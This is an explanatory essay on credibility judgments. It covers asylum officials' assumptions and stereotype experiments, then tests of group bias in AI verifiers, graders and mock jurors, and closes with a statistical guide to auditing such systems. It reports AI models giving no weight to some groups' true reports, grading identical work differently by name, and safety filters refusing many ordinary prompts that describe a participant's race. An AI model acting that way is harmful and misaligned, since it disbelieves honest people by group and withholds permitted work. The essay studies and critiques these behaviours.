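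The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, tells officials to consider how plausible and detailed an asylum seeker's account is, and how consistent it is with itself and with other evidence. British officials must apply similar criteria. According to *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations*, UNHCR says officials should use plausibility with considerable caution and never as the only ground for refusal. They should rely on independent, up-to-date evidence and explain their reasoning. UNHCR recommends asking about the "realistic likelihood of events", but this leaves open whose sense of what is realistic should count.

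The legal scholar Michael Kagan would drop the plausibility requirement because, as Herlihy and colleagues report, he argues that it "adds nothing". If an official can point to information about the country that contradicts the story, the problem is inconsistency with outside evidence. Otherwise, the official is relying only on common sense, which differs from one country to the next.

Baade and Gölz argue that plausibility judgments have a place. They quote a British tribunal's doubts about a man from the Democratic Republic of Congo who said he had torn himself from a guard's grip, evaded five more and vaulted a two-metre wall without anyone firing a shot. A country report is unlikely to settle whether he did. They also point out that distortions such as trauma or a bad interpreter, though always possible, are not always present, and that a good interview can often detect them. For example,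 an applicant who can't give a date may know whether something happened before or after a wedding.

Even a careful reading of content provides only moderately strong evidence. In some controlled experiments that Baade and Gölz cite, assessments that followed the standard criteria were wrong about 30% of the time. If errors were as common for true accounts as for false ones, a true account would be about 2.3 times as likely as a false one to get a favourable assessment. The assessors in those experiments worked from transcripts, so officials who can ask questions may do better.

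### What officials assume about how people behave

Herlihy and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind 30 decisions by British immigration judges, dated between 2001 and 2007. Every decision contained some belief about what people would have done in the situation described. One judge found it implausible that a frightened family would go to investigate after seeing a man throw something into their garden. Another did not believe that a family would have had a car ready packed with its important documents. Judges also held it against applicants that they had stayed where they said they were in danger.

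The judges did not always agree. One accepted an account that did "stretch the imagination", saying this was not enough reason to disbelieve it. In a case about sexual orientation, a judge decided from watching the applicant that "his behaviour supports the appellant's assertion" of being gay. A stereotype seems to have helped that man, but it could hurt an applicant who behaves differently. Two law firms supplied the decisions, so the sample can't show how common any of these assumptions were. Herlihy and colleagues do not say which of the assumptions were false.

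The Finnish study covers 56 decisions made in 2017 and 2018 by the officials who decide cases first. The researchers counted 449 assumptions, of which 72.4% led to disbelief or a negative evaluation. In one case, an official thought it implausible that a woman knew her rapist's name, because she said she had been partly unconscious. In another, officials reasoned that someone with a history of substance abuse could be expected to avoid alcohol if it caused serious problems. Others doubted that armed groups would try to recruit people who were young or had no military skills, or that a law firm would send a letter with several typos. Some officials expected a threat to fade within months and others within several years.

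The finding that 72% of Finnish officials' assumptions counted against applicants cannot be generalized to all their decisions. Finland does not require officials to explain why they grant asylum, so 47 of the 56 decisions studied were refusals. More than a third of the assumptions concerned plausibility, but most of those were judgments that a threat was not aimed at the applicant personally, which is partly a legal question and often drew on country reports. The researchers also had to decide what counted as an assumption, and when two of them worked separately to check the method, both identified 88 of 109.

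Neither study shows that an applicant's group changed a verdict. An official who thinks addicts can simply stop drinking may think so of everyone. Such an assumption becomes a stereotype when the official mistakes one group's habits for human nature, as did the one who expected exact dates. To show that this affects outcomes, researchers have to compare groups. Baade and Gölz mention a German study which found that men, Muslims and people whose cases were decided in more conservative areas were less likely to receive protection, and that such decisions were more common when officials were overworked or had little information. The researchers took this as a sign of prejudice. But applicants from different groups may also have had different claims, so the outcomes alone don't prove it.

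Appeals correct some mistakes. In 2008, British judges allowed 23% of 10,720 appeals, although some succeeded because circumstances had changed. But an appeal is a weak check on an assumption that the judge shares, and the Finnish officials held much the same beliefs as the appeal judges in earlier British and Australian research. *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* identifies one reason such beliefs persist. Decision-makers regularly receive impartial expert information about applicants' countries of origin, but no comparable supply of evidence about memory or behaviour. An official may therefore never learn that they are wrong about how people remember a rape, for example.

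### Two experiments with photographs

In *Experimenting with Credibility in Refugee Adjudication* (2020), Rehaag and Evans Cameron varied only the group cue in an asylum seeker's file. They had 284 first-year law students in Canada read about the same man, who was seeking asylum because he was gay, and decide whether his claim about his sexuality was credible. Some students saw a photograph of a man who fitted Western stereotypes of gay men, some saw one of a man who did not, and the rest saw no photograph.

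| Photograph | Students who found him credible |
|---|---|
| Fitted the stereotype | 88% |
| None | 85.3% |
| Did not fit the stereotype | 75.5% |

Compared with having no photograph, the man did only slightly better with the stereotypical photograph and almost ten points worse with the other one. Only one student mentioned his looks when explaining the decision. Each group had about 95 students, so the 12.5-point gap between the two photographs could plausibly be as small as two points or as large as 23. The students also took part in a second credibility experiment, which may have influenced their answers.

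In *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments of Sexual Orientation*, Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the result with 383 heterosexual graduates in Britain. They adapted the Canadian file, adding lesbian applicants and three regions of origin, and used software to make a more feminine and a more masculine version of each face in the photographs. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how credible it was that the person was gay or lesbian, and how confident they were. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

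| Applicant | Fitted the stereotype | Did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| Lesbian | 64.4 | 62.6 |

The differences are well within what chance would produce, and region of origin made no significant difference either. Together, the ratings are compatible with anything from a penalty of about four points for fitting the stereotype to a benefit of about six. Six points is a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas the Canadian result corresponds to about a third on a roughly comparable scale. An effect as large as the Canadian one is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

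The conditions may also have hidden an effect. The photograph showed only a head and appeared once, at the start of a file of nearly 3,500 words. Participants had just read a warning about stereotypes and answered a question on it. Ekelund and colleagues call their manipulation relatively weak and warn against concluding that stereotypes play no part in real decisions. They also cite 2018 research in which appearance mattered more in live hearings than in written files. No participant in either experiment was an asylum official.

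The strongest predictor of credibility in the British experiment was how moral the applicant seemed. Ekelund and colleagues suggest that participants may have been judging whether the person was honest more than whether the person fitted a category. That is possible, but participants rated how society would see the applicant's character, and they did so after judging the claim. Believing the claim may have led them to give higher moral ratings.

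Even if the stereotype about appearance were partly true, it would justify very little doubt about an applicant who looks masculine. Suppose that 30% of gay men and 10% of other men look feminine to an official. A masculine appearance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.78, which lowers a 50% probability that the applicant is gay only to 44%. A feminine appearance would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3, if nobody could imitate it. But Ekelund and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that lawyers sometimes advise applicants to present themselves in the way officials expect. Once people with false claims can do that as easily as people with true ones, a feminine appearance is no longer evidence, and relying on it still hurts honest applicants who don't present themselves that way.

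Officials have counted both looking gay and not looking gay against people. Some have told feminine lesbians that they do not look gay enough, while others have reasoned that someone visibly gay can't have been very afraid.

Official guidance now discourages judgments of this kind. *Putting People in Boxes* describes how officials once expected intimate photographs and proof of sexual relationships, and now expect an emotional journey towards self-discovery. It cites a 2022 European Union survey in which officials knew that they should avoid Western stereotypes, but seemed to give more weight to how applicants discovered their identity than to the situation in their country of origin. Interviewers using one widely accepted model look for experiences of difference, stigma, shame and harm. Many gay people have had these experiences, and the model may be fairer than judging clothes and gestures.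 But the true story of an applicant who never felt ashamed fits the model badly, and someone with a false claim can learn to tell the expected story.

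## What tests of AI systems show about group bias in credibility judgments

Researchers test AI systems for group bias much as the photograph experiments tested people. In an identity swap test, they change only the group of the person or source named in an item and check whether the verdict changes. A good test also measures how often the verdict changes by chance.

Few of these tests measure whether a model judges a factual claim to be true. Most measure a similar judgment, such as a grade, a level of agreement or the size of a loan, so they are weaker evidence about verification.

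### When the speaker changes

*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary fact-check. Six models labelled each statement true or false with the speaker's job title in a neutral, a male and a female form. The researchers took the majority verdict over several runs and counted how often it differed between two forms of the title. This flip rate ranged from 5.8% for Qwen-3 14B (neutral against male) to 23.6% for Llama 3.2 3B.

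The highest figure may have little to do with gender. Llama 3.2 3B changed 23.1% to 23.6% of its verdicts whichever two forms the researchers compared, as a partly random model would. If its verdicts were random with even odds on 46% of the statements and always the same on the rest, any two passes would disagree on 23% of all statements. Majority voting does little to stabilize verdicts when the odds are nearly even.

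The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random changes do not favour one gender. Five models showed a statistically significant lean. The strongest leans were in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled more statements false when the speaker was male. Their standardised effects were 0.11 to 0.17, below the 0.2 that usually counts as a small effect. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that a source's age and gender had a weak influence when models chose between two tables.

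A true-or-false verdict does not show how much weight the model gave to the speaker's word. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured that weight with a game in which Bayes' rule supplies the right answer. One urn holds mostly red chips, and another holds the same proportion of blue ones. The model has to judge which urn is in use. It sees one chip itself, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the participant's reliability. The report's value follows from that estimate:

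likelihood ratio of a report of red = [(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]

Here p is the share of red chips in the red urn and q is the participant's reliability. If p is 0.7, a reliability of 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.63. A reliability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, so the report has no effect in the model.

The researchers changed only the description of the participant, using 22 versions that included "another participant", someone left-handed and "a Black male professor". They ran 6,600 sessions on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2025 and 2026. Many answers were exactly 0.5 and almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that setting a report aside is a separate decision and not just extreme distrust. The table shows how often each configuration set reports aside, and how reliable it rated the participants whose reports it did assess.

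| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside, Black participant | Set aside, white participant | Reliability if assessed, Black | Reliability if assessed, white | Overall difference (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
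| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |

Only Luna clearly put Black participants at a disadvantage. Terra set aside more reports from white participants, while Opus assessed everyone and judged Black participants slightly more credible. Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant difference between the groups in how often they set reports aside. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, often gave no answer because a safety filter refused 66% of the prompts describing a Black participant and 41% of those describing a white one.

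Comparing averages can hide group bias. Luna at high effort set aside 27% of the Black male professor's reports and 10% of the white one's, but its average trust in both was 0.77 because it gave the Black professor more credit when it did assess him. An audit that leaves out refusals and non-answers would find a small advantage for Black participants.

Arnold and colleagues think some models discard a person's report along with the description because training teaches them not to use race. Luna's explanations often included a statement that race had played no part. But models gave the same explanations with reliabilities from 0.5 to 1.0, so the explanations are poor evidence of the cause. Models also discarded more reports when given irrelevant details, such as that the person was left-handed. Whatever the cause, the effect on the participant resembles that of a hostile stereotype, since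 a true report is given no weight.

The results also depended on the word used to describe the group. In English, 65% of Luna and Terra's explanations for setting reports aside referred to identity when the description used "Black". In Spanish, the figure was 70% for *afrodescendiente* and zero for *negro*, so a test that uses only one label for a group can miss a bias that another label would reveal.

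Two obvious instructions made the problem worse for Luna at low effort. Warning it that reports are not always accurate raised the share of reports it set aside to 72% for Black participants and 37% for white participants. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside between 63% and 93% of reports from each group, including participants with no description.

Feedback worked better. In a version with twelve rounds, the researchers scored each reliability estimate and then showed the model whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white participants differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations. This outcome-based updating depends on learning the truth soon after each report, which a fact-checking system often can't do. Reports about chips are also much simpler than real testimony.

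### When the author of an answer or opinion changes

Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, looked for a similar bias in grading. Their models are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. In the first of two tests, a model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and had to guess which student had written each, with only a list of racial groups to choose from. The measure was:

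correctness attribution bias = largest value, across groups, of P(group | correct) − P(group | incorrect)

A model's bias in linking a group to incorrect solutions is the share of incorrect solutions it assigned to that group minus the share of correct solutions it assigned to them. On mathematics problems, all five models associated incorrect solutions most strongly with Black students, with a bias of 20 to 38 percentage points. On coding problems, three models did the same, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 associated incorrect solutions most strongly with white students. When the options were male and female, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini assigned more of the incorrect solutions to men.

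The models had to guess with little other information, so this test shows that they had learned an association, but not that they use it when grading. GPT-4o declined to answer 14% of the mathematics questions and 28% of the coding questions.

In the second test, the researchers asked for grades on each answer under different identities and counted the share of answers that received more than one grade. For a baseline, they switched between meaningless placeholders such as "XXXXX" instead of identities.

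| Task | What changed | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Race | 17% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Gender | 13% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Placeholder | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | Race | 14% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Coding | Gender | 8% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Coding | Placeholder | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Essays | Race | 16.7% | 6.7% | 10% | 13.3% |
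| Essays | Gender | 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Essays | Placeholder | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

In most rows, changes of identity moved grades more than the placeholders did. Zhou and Di Eugenio call this pattern consistent, but Gemini's essay grades changed more often with placeholders than with race or gender. Race is also more likely than gender to show differences by chance, because it compares four groups instead of two. Suppose a model randomly gives a stray grade 5% of the time. Two versions of an answer will get different grades 9.5% of the time, and four versions will do so 18.5% of the time. Unless the baseline also used four placeholders, it understates how much of the effect of race is noise.

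The essay figures are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests there were only 30 essays. If so, Claude's 6.7% represents two essays, too few to show a preference for any group.

The grades did not follow the pattern of the guesses either. GPT-4o's largest racial difference in mathematics favoured Black students over white ones, on 8% of the problems. In essays, three of the four models most often marked down Asian students relative to Hispanic ones, and Gemini marked them down relative to white ones. In one blatant case, a model gave full marks to "Emily" for solving a simple equation and none to "Ebony" for the same solution, even though its explanation of Ebony's supposed mistake ended with the same answer she gave. Asking for explanations had almost no effect on the bias in grades.

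*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) tested opinions rather than mathematics answers, which are right or wrong whoever wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics. All four then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

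When no author was named, average agreement among DeepSeek, Grok, o3-mini and Mistral was above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Naming a Chinese author lowered agreement in all four, most of all in DeepSeek, which is a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* mentions drops of "up to 75 percent" for DeepSeek, which seems to describe narrower cases than these averages.

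The effect depended heavily on the topic. Attributing statements about the environment to a Chinese author made no visible difference. For statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement scores were 1.2 points higher when the statements were attributed to Chinese authors than when they were unattributed, and 1.5 points lower when they were attributed to Americans. Grok gave lower scores to statements about healthcare when they were attributed to Americans. It scored one argument for universal public healthcare 95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was American, with the explanation that the argument did not fit the American system.

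DeepSeek gave a similar reason for lowering its score from 85 to 0 for a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, saying that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. That bears on the statement's authenticity, or whether a Chinese person is likely to have written it, not on whether its argument is sound. For a factual claim, the reasoning would often be backwards, since people seldom invent reports that go against their own side. However, the study did not test factual claims, and a change in agreement with an opinion can't be converted into an error rate for verification.

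*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) also suggests that identity matters most on contested subjects. When models graded one another's answers, revealing which model had written an answer made a negligible difference on factual questions and a significant one on geopolitical questions. The identities were those of AI models, so the result is not direct evidence about bias against groups of people.

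### When the model judges a person

Some tests measure how far a model would trust a person, without giving it a claim to check. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations with OpenAI and Gemini models. The models rated a senior manager or decided how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone starting a charity, how long to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions of these people differed in competence, kindness and honesty, as well as in age, gender and religion.

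Group effects appeared mainly where money was involved. Most models lent men about $5,000 more than women, and Jewish applicants received about $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model. In the donation task, a 60-year-old received up to $1,700 more than a 20-year-old. The ratings of managers and the decisions about guides and babysitters showed little sign of group bias, although one Gemini model trusted a 60-year-old guide less than a 20-year-old one.

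Lerman and Dover also put the scenarios to 1,000 people and found weaker and less consistent group effects than in the models. But only about 200 people answered each scenario, while each model ran each scenario more than 1,700 times on average. Repeated runs of one model also vary less than answers from different people. Some of the difference may therefore come from the lower statistical power of the human study.

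A loan decision also depends on more than whether the lender believes the applicant. A trial is closer to verification, since jurors have to decide what happened. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models read one of 24 versions of an eight-page transcript from a sexual assault trial, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the delay before the report. Across 2,304 responses, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones. Human jurors in the original experiment had also been harsher on white defendants.

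The models judged white defendants to be more typical sex offenders and less credible, and these ratings partly accounted for the difference. The number of accusers mattered far more than race, and having five accusers multiplied the odds of conviction by about 18. Race had no significant effect on Claude's estimates of guilt, but those estimates barely varied.

The result also depended on how the researchers presented the transcripts. o1 judged white defendants more likely to be guilty when it received one transcript at a time, but showed no racial preference when it received two that differed only in the defendant's race. The comparison may have made the purpose of the test obvious, so a swap test should present the versions separately.

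### When the cue is the way someone writes

A model can detect a person's group without a label. In the best-known study of this, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgments about the speakers. According to a summary by Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English in simulated criminal cases and recommended harsher punishments for them. Training that had reduced open expressions of racism had not removed this prejudice.

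In 2023, Liang and colleagues found a related problem with detectors of AI-written text, which wrongly flagged essays by non-native speakers of English. They traced the errors to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Learners and machines both tend to write more predictably. The detectors made the same mistake as an official who expects exact dates from everyone, because predictable writing is much weaker evidence of a machine when the writer may be a learner.

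The models tested in both studies are now out of date, but later work has found that writing style can still affect bias. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, inserted typical learners' mistakes into standard bias tests and ran them on five open-weight models. One test uses sentences such as "The farmer visited the librarian and asked him about the library hours", and the model must identify who "him" refers to. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job minus its accuracy when it does not.

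On error-free text, bias scores ranged from 6.7 to 29.2 points. Bias rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points when 10% of words contained errors, and by 2.6 to 4.4 points when 20% did. Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of their words. Mistakes with prepositions had the largest and most consistent effect, and further training on text with errors reduced the increase in bias.

In a different test, models chose who should receive an opportunity. They favoured women over men from the start, and at the highest error rate four of the five favoured women more strongly. None of these tasks measures whether a model treats a learner as less credible, but the results suggest that when a text is harder for a model to process, the model relies more on its existing associations with groups. The same could happen when a verifier checks a true report written in broken English, but that would need a separate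 test.

### When the claim is about a group

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have examined whether AI verifiers reject true claims more often when they contradict a stereotype than when they fit one, or accept false claims more readily when they fit. Such a test would need all four kinds of claim, equally well documented, and researchers would have to establish independently whether each claim was true.

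The closest design comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Claim verification uses much the same three labels. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) pairs "The nurse is playing tennis" with "The man is playing tennis". The right label is "neither", because the first sentence doesn't give the nurse's gender, but a model that associates nurses with women will label the pair a contradiction. The design can therefore detect when a model relies on a stereotype because evidence is missing, but not whether it would still do so given clear evidence that the nurse was a man.

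*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions about people described in a short text, which sometimes contained the answer and sometimes did not. Several models made stereotyped errors in both cases, and the bias was stronger when the text lacked the answer and the correct response was "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4 made no stereotyped errors, although it did not always give the same answer when asked again. The errors on texts that contained the answer are the most worrying for verification, because the models gave the stereotyped answer despite having the evidence. However, the texts were invented scenarios, and answering a question about one differs from judging a published claim against several sources.

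Many stereotype tests deliberately do not check whether the stereotypes are accurate. *WarBias* (2026) covers 120 stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, such as the belief that they constantly depend on assistance. It counts applying any of these to individuals regardless of their circumstances as stereotyping, and does not assess whether the stereotype is statistically true of the group. A model could score perfectly on such a test by avoiding every generalisation about displaced people, and still wrongly reject an accurate report on how many of them receive aid.

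In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which group has the highest or lowest value on 19 American statistics, such as life expectancy, voter turnout and recorded crime. They also asked about individual cases, such as which of four people had probably been shoplifting, and sometimes first told the models which groups had the highest and lowest rates. In their view, a fair model should choose at random in these cases.

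Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and an even spread of answers across groups conflict. If there is one right answer from k options and a model gives it with probability a, the spread can be no higher than:

maximum spread = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

With four groups, a model that guesses can reach the maximum score of 1, while one that is right 70% of the time can reach at most 0.68, and one that is always right scores 0. An even spread of answers makes sense when nothing in a question distinguishes the four suspects, but a verifier asked about a published statistic should give the documented answer. The factual questions also do not separate facts that fit a stereotype from facts that contradict one, so a high overall score could hide errors concentrated in the facts that contradict stereotypes.

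Efforts to avoid harm might introduce their own bias. According to *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 refused to write supporting text for potentially harmful claims but readily wrote refutations. A system that uses such text to search for evidence could favor evidence against a true but unflattering claim about a group. In this study, steering the model towards one side changed about half of the documents it retrieved but shifted final verdicts by no more than 4%. This result does not show how much verdicts would shift for claims about groups in particular.

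### AI in asylum work

Asylum decisions often depend on the applicant's credibility, but neither of the following AI systems judges it.

The British Home Office has piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The tool could influence their decisions, because a summary might keep an apparent contradiction and omit the applicant's explanation for it. An identity swap test could show whether this happens more often to some groups, by changing the nationality in a transcript and comparing which details the summaries keep. No such test of the tool appears to have been published.

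*LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) uses models to study decisions that people have already made. Refugee law experts labelled 273 written decisions by Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board according to whether the board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether the assessment was positive or negative. Two of the experts, working separately, disagreed on only four of the 200 decisions in the test set. The researchers then tested how well 21 open-weight models could assign the same labels, using 30 different prompts.

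The models therefore classify what the board wrote and do not assess whether the applicant told the truth. In one case, the board granted protection to a Somali citizen who had arrived in Denmark as a teenager, concluding that she had never been to Somalia and had no family there. The experts labelled this a positive assessment because the board had accepted her account of the facts. A model can give the same label without testing whether the board was right to believe her.

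The outcome of a case is a poor substitute for this label, because the board can believe an applicant's account and still find that the applicant would be safe at home. The board had assessed credibility positively in 80.6% of the cases where it overturned a refusal, but negatively in only 66.3% of the cases where it upheld one.

Accurate labels would let researchers look for group differences in thousands of decisions, whereas earlier Danish studies had to rely on small samples labelled by hand. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the models promising but inconsistent, and recommend against relying on a single model. Even a model that is accurate overall could mislead a study of bias. If it mislabelled decisions about one nationality more often than others, its errors could look like prejudice by the board or conceal it.

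## Auditing a verification system and correcting it

A verification system combines a model, a search tool, a prompt and rules for turning evidence into a verdict. Published tests usually cover only the model, and often an older version of it. Anyone who relies on a verification system therefore needs to test the whole system on claims like the ones it will check.

The auditor should first fix the model version and settings, then run the same items several times. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compared the same pairs of answers ten times. One gave the same verdict all ten times on 76% to 82% of the pairs, and the other on 92.5%. An auditor who doesn't know how often verdicts change between identical runs may mistake random changes for effects of whatever the test varies.

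### Six tests

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No evidence | Passages about other claims replace the relevant ones | Claim, prompt, amount of text | A verdict of "true" or "false" |
| 2. Evidence reversed | The evidence supports the claim, then contradicts it | Claim, source, length | The same verdict both times |
| 3. Source hidden, then shown | The source's name and web address | Text of the report | A bigger change than the source's record justifies |
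| 4. Copies and independent reports | One report, three copies of it, or three reports from people who gathered the facts separately | Claim, quality of each source | Copies raise acceptance, or independent reports don't |
| 5. Identity swap | The group label, with two meaningless labels as a baseline | Everything else | Verdicts turn against one group more often |
| 6. Stereotype test | Whether the claim is true, and whether it fits a stereotype | Strength of the documents, wording | More true claims rejected when they contradict the stereotype |

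The first two tests affect how to interpret the others. If a system ignores evidence, any group difference in its verdicts probably comes from its priors, and better documents won't remove it.

For the first test, unrelated passages are better than an empty page, which could itself lead the model to abstain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 300 claims from the AVeriTeC collection. Given only unrelated passages, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't count all of these as errors, because a model may remember the right answer. Claims about invented people and places avoid that ambiguity.

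The auditor should also log what caused each "cannot tell", because different causes need different repairs. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the model may have abstained, or a validation rule may have overridden the model's verdict.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look more directly for reliance on memory. Deng and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it checked claims with and without evidence. As they deleted evidence, the activity moved towards the no-evidence pattern, though only slightly on scientific claims (from 0.427 to 0.456 on their measure of alignment).

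In the second test, a system that answers "false" both times is too sceptical, and one that answers "true" both times is too trusting. The third test is harder to interpret, because a source with a good record should sometimes change a verdict. It also requires hiding the source properly. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had AI agents choose products, hotels and research papers from search results. Revealing the sources raised the agents' preference for favoured sites by 5.8 percentage points and lowered it for disfavoured ones by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone caused more than 80% of this change, so deleting a publisher's name but leaving the link does little to hide the source.

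The fourth test needs true claims as well as false ones. Metales and colleagues tested their judges on lies about well-known facts and on facts that had changed in the study's simulated world. With three copies of a report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of the lies and 11% of the genuine changes. With three differently worded reports, it accepted 31% and 41%. An auditor who looked only at lies would have missed how often the judge rejected genuine changes. A real audit should use reports from journalists known to have worked separately, because different wording doesn't make reports independent.

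### An identity swap with numbers

Suppose an auditor runs 400 claims through a system twice, once with the speaker labelled as a member of group A and once as a member of group B. The two versions run in separate sessions. The verdict is the same for 358 claims. In 30 cases the system accepts the claim from A and rejects it from B, and in 12 cases it does the opposite.

difference = (30 − 12) / 400 = 4.5 percentage points

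The system therefore rejects 4.5 points more claims when they come from B. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 points.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, shows whether chance could easily produce such a split. It ignores the 358 claims with matching verdicts, since they don't favour either group. If the labels made no difference, each of the other 42 would be equally likely to go against A or B, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of 12 or fewer heads in 42 tosses, then doubles the total to include equally uneven splits in the other direction:

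p = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

C(42, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 42 tosses. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about eight times in 1,000, so the lean against B is probably real.

Pairing the claims makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the system rejected 190 of the 400 claims with label A and 208 with label B. A test that treated these as two unrelated sets of claims would give a p-value of about 0.20, and the auditor would probably dismiss the difference.

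The result still depends on how the auditor chose the claims and comparisons. If the 400 claims are ten versions of each of 40 stories, one odd story could produce several of the changes, and the p-value would be too low. If the auditor compares every pair among six groups, that makes 15 comparisons. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by 15, giving 0.12, which is weak evidence.

### What the placeholder baseline adds

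The auditor then repeats the audit with two meaningless labels, such as "group X" and "group Y". Suppose 36 verdicts change, 19 against Y and 17 against X. The system is evidently unstable. Most of the 42 changes in the first audit might have happened with any labels, so it would be wrong to report that group identity decided 10.5% of the verdicts. But the changes in the second audit are almost evenly split, so instability doesn't explain the first audit's lean of 18 against B. If the second audit had shown a similar lean, the auditor would suspect a fault in the test, such as always running one version first.

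Placeholders also help show which group the system treats unusually. If it rejects 191 claims with a placeholder, 190 with label A and 208 with label B, it is penalising B rather than favouring A.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, used a similar baseline for decisions about loans, hiring, sentencing and other matters. Changing only punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5% of decisions. Changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.2%, while changing credentials altered 5.8%. They infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. The result doesn't fully support this, because the 2.2% of decisions that changed could all have gone against one group. The study also tested each model on only about 100 identity swaps, and most models changed two decisions or fewer.

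A much larger audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), shows why the direction of rating changes matters. It had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed in the patient's name and gender. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, more than any other model, but the changes went almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1's changes were the most one-sided, and it underrated the urgency of women's cases 2.15 times as often as men's.

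### How equal accuracy can hide unequal treatment

Suppose that 200 of the 400 claims in the worked audit are true and 200 are false.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 170 | 161 |
| True claims rejected | 30 | 39 |
| False claims rejected | 160 | 169 |
| False claims accepted | 40 | 31 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups, but it rejects 15% of true claims from A and 19.5% from B, so an honest speaker from B is 30% more likely to be disbelieved. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because the system also correctly rejects nine more of B's false claims, which offsets the extra errors but doesn't help B's honest speakers.

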